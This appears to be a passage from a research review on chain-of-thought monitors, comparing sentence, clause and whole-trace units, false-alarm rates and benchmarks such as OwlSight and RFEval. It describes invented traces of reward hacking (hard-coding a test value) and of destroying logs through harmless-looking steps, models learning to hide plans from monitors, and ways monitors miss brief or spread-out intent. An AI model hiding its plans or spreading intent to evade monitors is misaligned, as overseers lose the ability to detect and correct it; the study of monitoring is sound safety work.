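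Their measure of separation is a difference between averages, so it doesn't show how many sentences a monitor would wrongly flag at any given threshold. The researchers also compared one harmful prompt with one safe prompt, reading the monitor token by token even though its labels came from sentences. The harmful prompt produced higher readings for several behaviours, but the safe one also triggered "flag the prompt as harmful" during the first few tokens, as did other safe prompts. This might reflect a routine check on every request. A monitor that raised an alarm whenever a single token had a high reading would flag many safe traces, while one that averaged over sentences might not.

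### Changing the question instead of the text

A monitor can also look for something more or less specific in the same text. In *OwlSight*, Yan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter monitor that receives a trace and a description of what to look for. The monitor might be told to check whether a particular authority cue moved the model towards answer B or, more generally, whether the model gave in to outside pressure.

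They tested monitors on 15,971 traces across eleven categories, such as deception, privacy and reward hacking. The scores below are the same product of rates used in OpenAI's evaluations, multiplied by 100.

| Monitor | Specific description | General description |
|---|---|---|
| OwlSight | 69.57 | 66.80 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 68.25 | 55.09 |
| Grok 4.6 | 66.35 | 52.49 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 53.45 | 52.64 |
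| DeepSeek-V4 | 39.00 | 38.99 |

Scores in some categories changed more than the averages did. On privacy, Qwen3.8-Flash fell from 66.74 with specific descriptions to 7.52 with general ones. On deception, GPT-5.6 Luna rose from 41.06 to 64.77. In both categories, the monitors judged the same traces, divided the same way, under both kinds of description. OwlSight's average was steadier, probably in part because its training included both kinds.

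A comparison between a sentence monitor and a whole-trace monitor needs to give both the same question. This is hard because some questions can't be answered from a small unit. For example, a monitor can tell from a single clause whether it proposes hard-coding a value, but usually can't tell whether the model gave in to pressure.

### Judging the same traces in steps and in blocks

The clearest direct test of unit size comes from an appendix to a study of faithfulness, or whether a model's stated reasoning leads to its answer. Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, insert a flawed argument for a wrong answer at the start of a model's reasoning, as if the model had written it, and let the model continue. They count the result as faithful if three conditions hold:

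1. In its original response, the model supports the same answer throughout, or explains what was wrong when it changes sides.
2. The model does the same after the insertion, starting from the inserted argument.
3. The insertion changes the side that the model takes in its reasoning or its final answer.

The main measure treats the reasoning as one block, so the original response has at most two places where the model could change sides without explanation: between the reasoning and an optional explanation, and between the explanation and the answer. The altered response has a third, between the inserted argument and the model's own reasoning. For the stricter measure, Han and colleagues split the reasoning at line breaks and list items and required each step to be consistent with the next.

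| Model | Faithful, in blocks | Faithful, step by step |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Llama-8B, all tasks | 58.46% | 30.70% |
| R1-Llama-8B, mathematics | 33.03% | 18.17% |
| Qwen3-32B, all tasks | 73.29% | 47.17% |
| Qwen3-32B, mathematics | 47.87% | 35.89% |

The models' behaviour is the same in both columns, but the stricter score falls because a single unexplained change fails a response, and responses with more steps have more places for one to occur. If each transition independently had a 97% chance of being consistent, a chain of five transitions would pass 86% of the time and a chain of forty only 30%.

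The example trace shows how a judge could fail a reasonable response. The trace as a whole ends in favour of fixing the loop, which agrees with a final answer that fixes it. But a judge who reads sentence by sentence will see the plan switch from hard-coding to fixing. The fourth sentence gives the reason, but the fifth adopts the new plan without repeating that reason, so a judge who compares only neighbouring sentences might call the change unexplained.

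Qwen3-32B was ahead on both measures, by 14.8 percentage points in blocks and 16.5 in steps. The ranking of tasks by difficulty was less consistent across the two measures, with a rank correlation of about 0.57 for R1-Llama-8B and 0.68 for Qwen3-32B. With seven tasks, a correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so these results are only weak evidence that the ranking stays the same when the unit changes.

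Han and colleagues kept blocks as the benchmark's unit because rules for finding steps don't transfer well between models, and because users tend to read a trace as a single justification. The first reason is strong because models lay out their text so differently. The second applies less to an overseer looking for one bad decision.

### False alarms add up

A monitor that flags a trace if it flags any unit has the same problem as the step-by-step faithfulness score. If it wrongly flags a share p of harmless units, independently, the share of harmless traces with at least one false alarm is

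1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

for a trace of n units. The mathematical traces that Chen and colleagues cut in two ways averaged about 112 paragraphs or 182 sentences. With p at 0.1%, a monitor would wrongly flag about 11% of these traces by paragraph and 17% by sentence. To keep false alarms to 1% of traces, it could wrongly flag only about one paragraph in 11,000 or one sentence in 18,000.

Both assumptions behind these figures are doubtful. False alarms probably cluster, since a harmless trace about computer viruses gives a monitor many chances to make the same mistake. With 182 sentences per trace and the same 0.1% false alarm rate per sentence, the share of traces wrongly flagged could range from 0.1%, if the monitor flagged either every sentence in a trace or none, to 18.2%, if no trace had more than one false alarm.

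The false-alarm rate per unit, p, may also depend on the unit's length. If it were proportional to length, switching from paragraphs to sentences would lower p to about 0.06%, and the share of traces flagged would stay at 11%. A developer therefore has to measure p separately for each type of unit.

Whole-trace verdicts avoid this multiplication, but more text can still cause more false alarms. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), AI overseers judged work accompanied by traces at four levels of detail and caught at least 99.3% of planted errors at every level. With more detailed traces, some overseers rejected more correct work, and the paper describes a 21-percentage-point increase in the false-alarm rate. Other overseers showed no such increase.

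Small units have an advantage when the evidence appears more than once. If three sentences reveal a plan and a monitor has an independent 50% chance of catching each, it will catch at least one 87.5% of the time.

A developer could use this by requiring two flagged units before raising an alarm. With 182 sentences and p at 0.1%, false alarms would fall from 17% of traces to about 1.5%. But the rule would miss the plan to cheat in the example, because the whole plan is in one sentence. A clause monitor might flag both "but hard-coding 17 would pass the test" and "so I'll do that", in which case the same words would raise an alarm.

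The share of flagged units also changes with the unit:

| Unit | Flagged in the example | Share of units | Share of words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraph | The whole trace | 1 of 1 (100%) | 100% |
| Sentence | The third sentence | 1 of 5 (20%) | 30% |
| Clause | "so I'll do that" | 1 of 9 (11%) | 8% |

Using smaller units can raise or lower the share of a trace that counts as incriminating. Suppose a trace of 112 paragraphs and 182 sentences has three incriminating sentences, or 1.6% of the sentences. If they are all in one paragraph, 0.9% of the paragraphs are incriminating, and if they are in three different paragraphs, 2.7% are. Reporting the share of words as well would make studies easier to compare, though that share also depends on how much surrounding text each flag covers.

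### Should a monitor flag a withdrawn plan?

A sentence monitor will probably flag the third sentence of the example trace. A clause monitor may miss the plan, because neither "but hard-coding 17 would pass the test" nor "so I'll do that" is incriminating on its own. A whole-trace monitor can detect that the model dropped the plan, so its verdict depends on whether its instructions classify a withdrawn plan as misbehaviour.

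One answer is that the trace shouldn't be flagged. The model considered a shortcut but, given what the user wanted, chose the honest repair, as a developer would hope. Flagging such traces would waste reviewers' time. If the flags were also used in training, the model might learn to leave its plans out of the trace, as happened with reward hacks in Google's small training run.

The labelling rules in *OwlSight* mostly support this answer. A trace that only mentions or recognises a behaviour doesn't count as an instance of it, and the deliberately difficult negative examples include plans that the model never carried out. For sabotage and reward hacking, a concrete step counts even if the attempt fails. The example would probably not count as reward hacking under these rules, but it might if the model had written the line that returns 17 and then deleted it.

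One argument for counting a withdrawn plan is that it reveals a tendency. Suppose a model plans to cheat in one task in 100 and withdraws the plan 95% of the time. It will then cheat in one task in 2,000, so a developer who counts plans will see the first sign of trouble about twenty times sooner than one who counts only completed cheating. Each trace is also a sample, so the model might not withdraw the plan the next time it attempts the same task. And the model may still cheat in its code after withdrawing the plan in its text, so someone has to check the code.

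The second argument justifies keeping a record, but not blocking the model's work. A monitor could serve both purposes by reporting that a plan appeared and, separately, whether the model withdrew it. A single yes-or-no verdict can't convey both facts, and separate verdicts on each sentence can't either unless something links the fifth sentence to the plan it replaces.

The cases in a benchmark often determine the unit of analysis. Yang and colleagues warn that a model may follow a misleading cue for a while and then correct itself, which makes both misses and false alarms more likely. But they count a sycophancy case as misbehaviour only if the model's final answer is the wrong one the cue suggested. A monitor's score on those cases is therefore weak evidence of how well it detects influence that the model later overcame.

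### Context and its costs

Much of the clause monitor's difficulty comes from missing context. The natural fix is to show it the surrounding text while asking about one unit. Chacón Menke and colleagues store each labelled sentence with the conversation that precedes it, and feed both to the model when they measure its internal activity.

Preceding text can't show that the model later withdrew the plan. A monitor that reviews finished traces can check the later text, but one that has to stop an action before it happens can't wait for it. Speed can matter a great deal, as in an incident where OpenAI's agents compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's analysis, cited by Yan and colleagues, found that trace monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

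Giving a monitor more context also takes more computation. Reading a trace of 144 sentences once means processing 4,208 tokens. If the monitor judges each sentence separately and rereads everything before it, the total rises to about 305,000 tokens, or 72 times as many, although storing earlier computations can avoid much of the repetition. Showing each sentence with only the five before it takes about 25,000 tokens, but a plan may refer to something further back.

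A monitor with context may also flag the wrong unit. It might flag the harmless sentence "Let me fix the loop instead" because the context includes the earlier plan to cheat. Verdicts on neighbouring units are then no longer independent, so a rule that requires two flags offers less protection against false alarms.

Yan and colleagues use overlapping windows mainly to handle very long traces, since most traces fit in one window. Each window holds up to 32,768 tokens, including the task and the description of what to look for, and shares 6,144 tokens with the next. The monitor scores every window, and the trace's score is the average of the two highest.

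Averaging the two highest window scores prevents one mistaken score from deciding the result, but it can also hide a brief plan. If the task description is short, about three quarters of a long trace appears in only one window, so a brief plan may raise only one score. If that window scores 0.9 and the next highest scores 0.1, the trace gets 0.5, which may fall below the threshold. Averaging all the windows would be worse, giving 0.18 if eight more windows scored 0.1. Taking only the highest score would keep the 0.9 but bring back the problem of accumulating false alarms.

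### Intent spread over harmless units

Sometimes no unit is suspicious even in context. Consider another invented trace:

> The log folder is getting large. I'll rename the old logs so that they start with "tmp". The nightly job deletes every file that starts with "tmp".

Each sentence describes ordinary maintenance, but together they describe a way to destroy the logs, which might be the only record of what the model did. A monitor that scores each sentence alone has nothing to flag, and splitting the trace into smaller units makes this worse. Showing the monitor the earlier sentences helps only if it connects the renaming with the nightly job. That connection is an inference the model never wrote down, so a list of the trace's claims would omit it too.

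Monitors that read the whole trace have access to every step, but they can still miss how the steps fit together. *When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short* introduces nine tasks in which traces may omit or misrepresent what drove the model's behaviour. Human reviewers and leading language models with optimised prompts often did no better than chance. The paper also tests classifiers that read the model's internal activity, methods based on word frequencies, and an AI agent with tools for studying the model. No method was best on every task.

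Word frequencies are unusual because they cover the whole trace but don't depend on the order of its steps. They could reveal influences like the hints Macar and colleagues studied, which acted gradually and made the word "Wait" less common.
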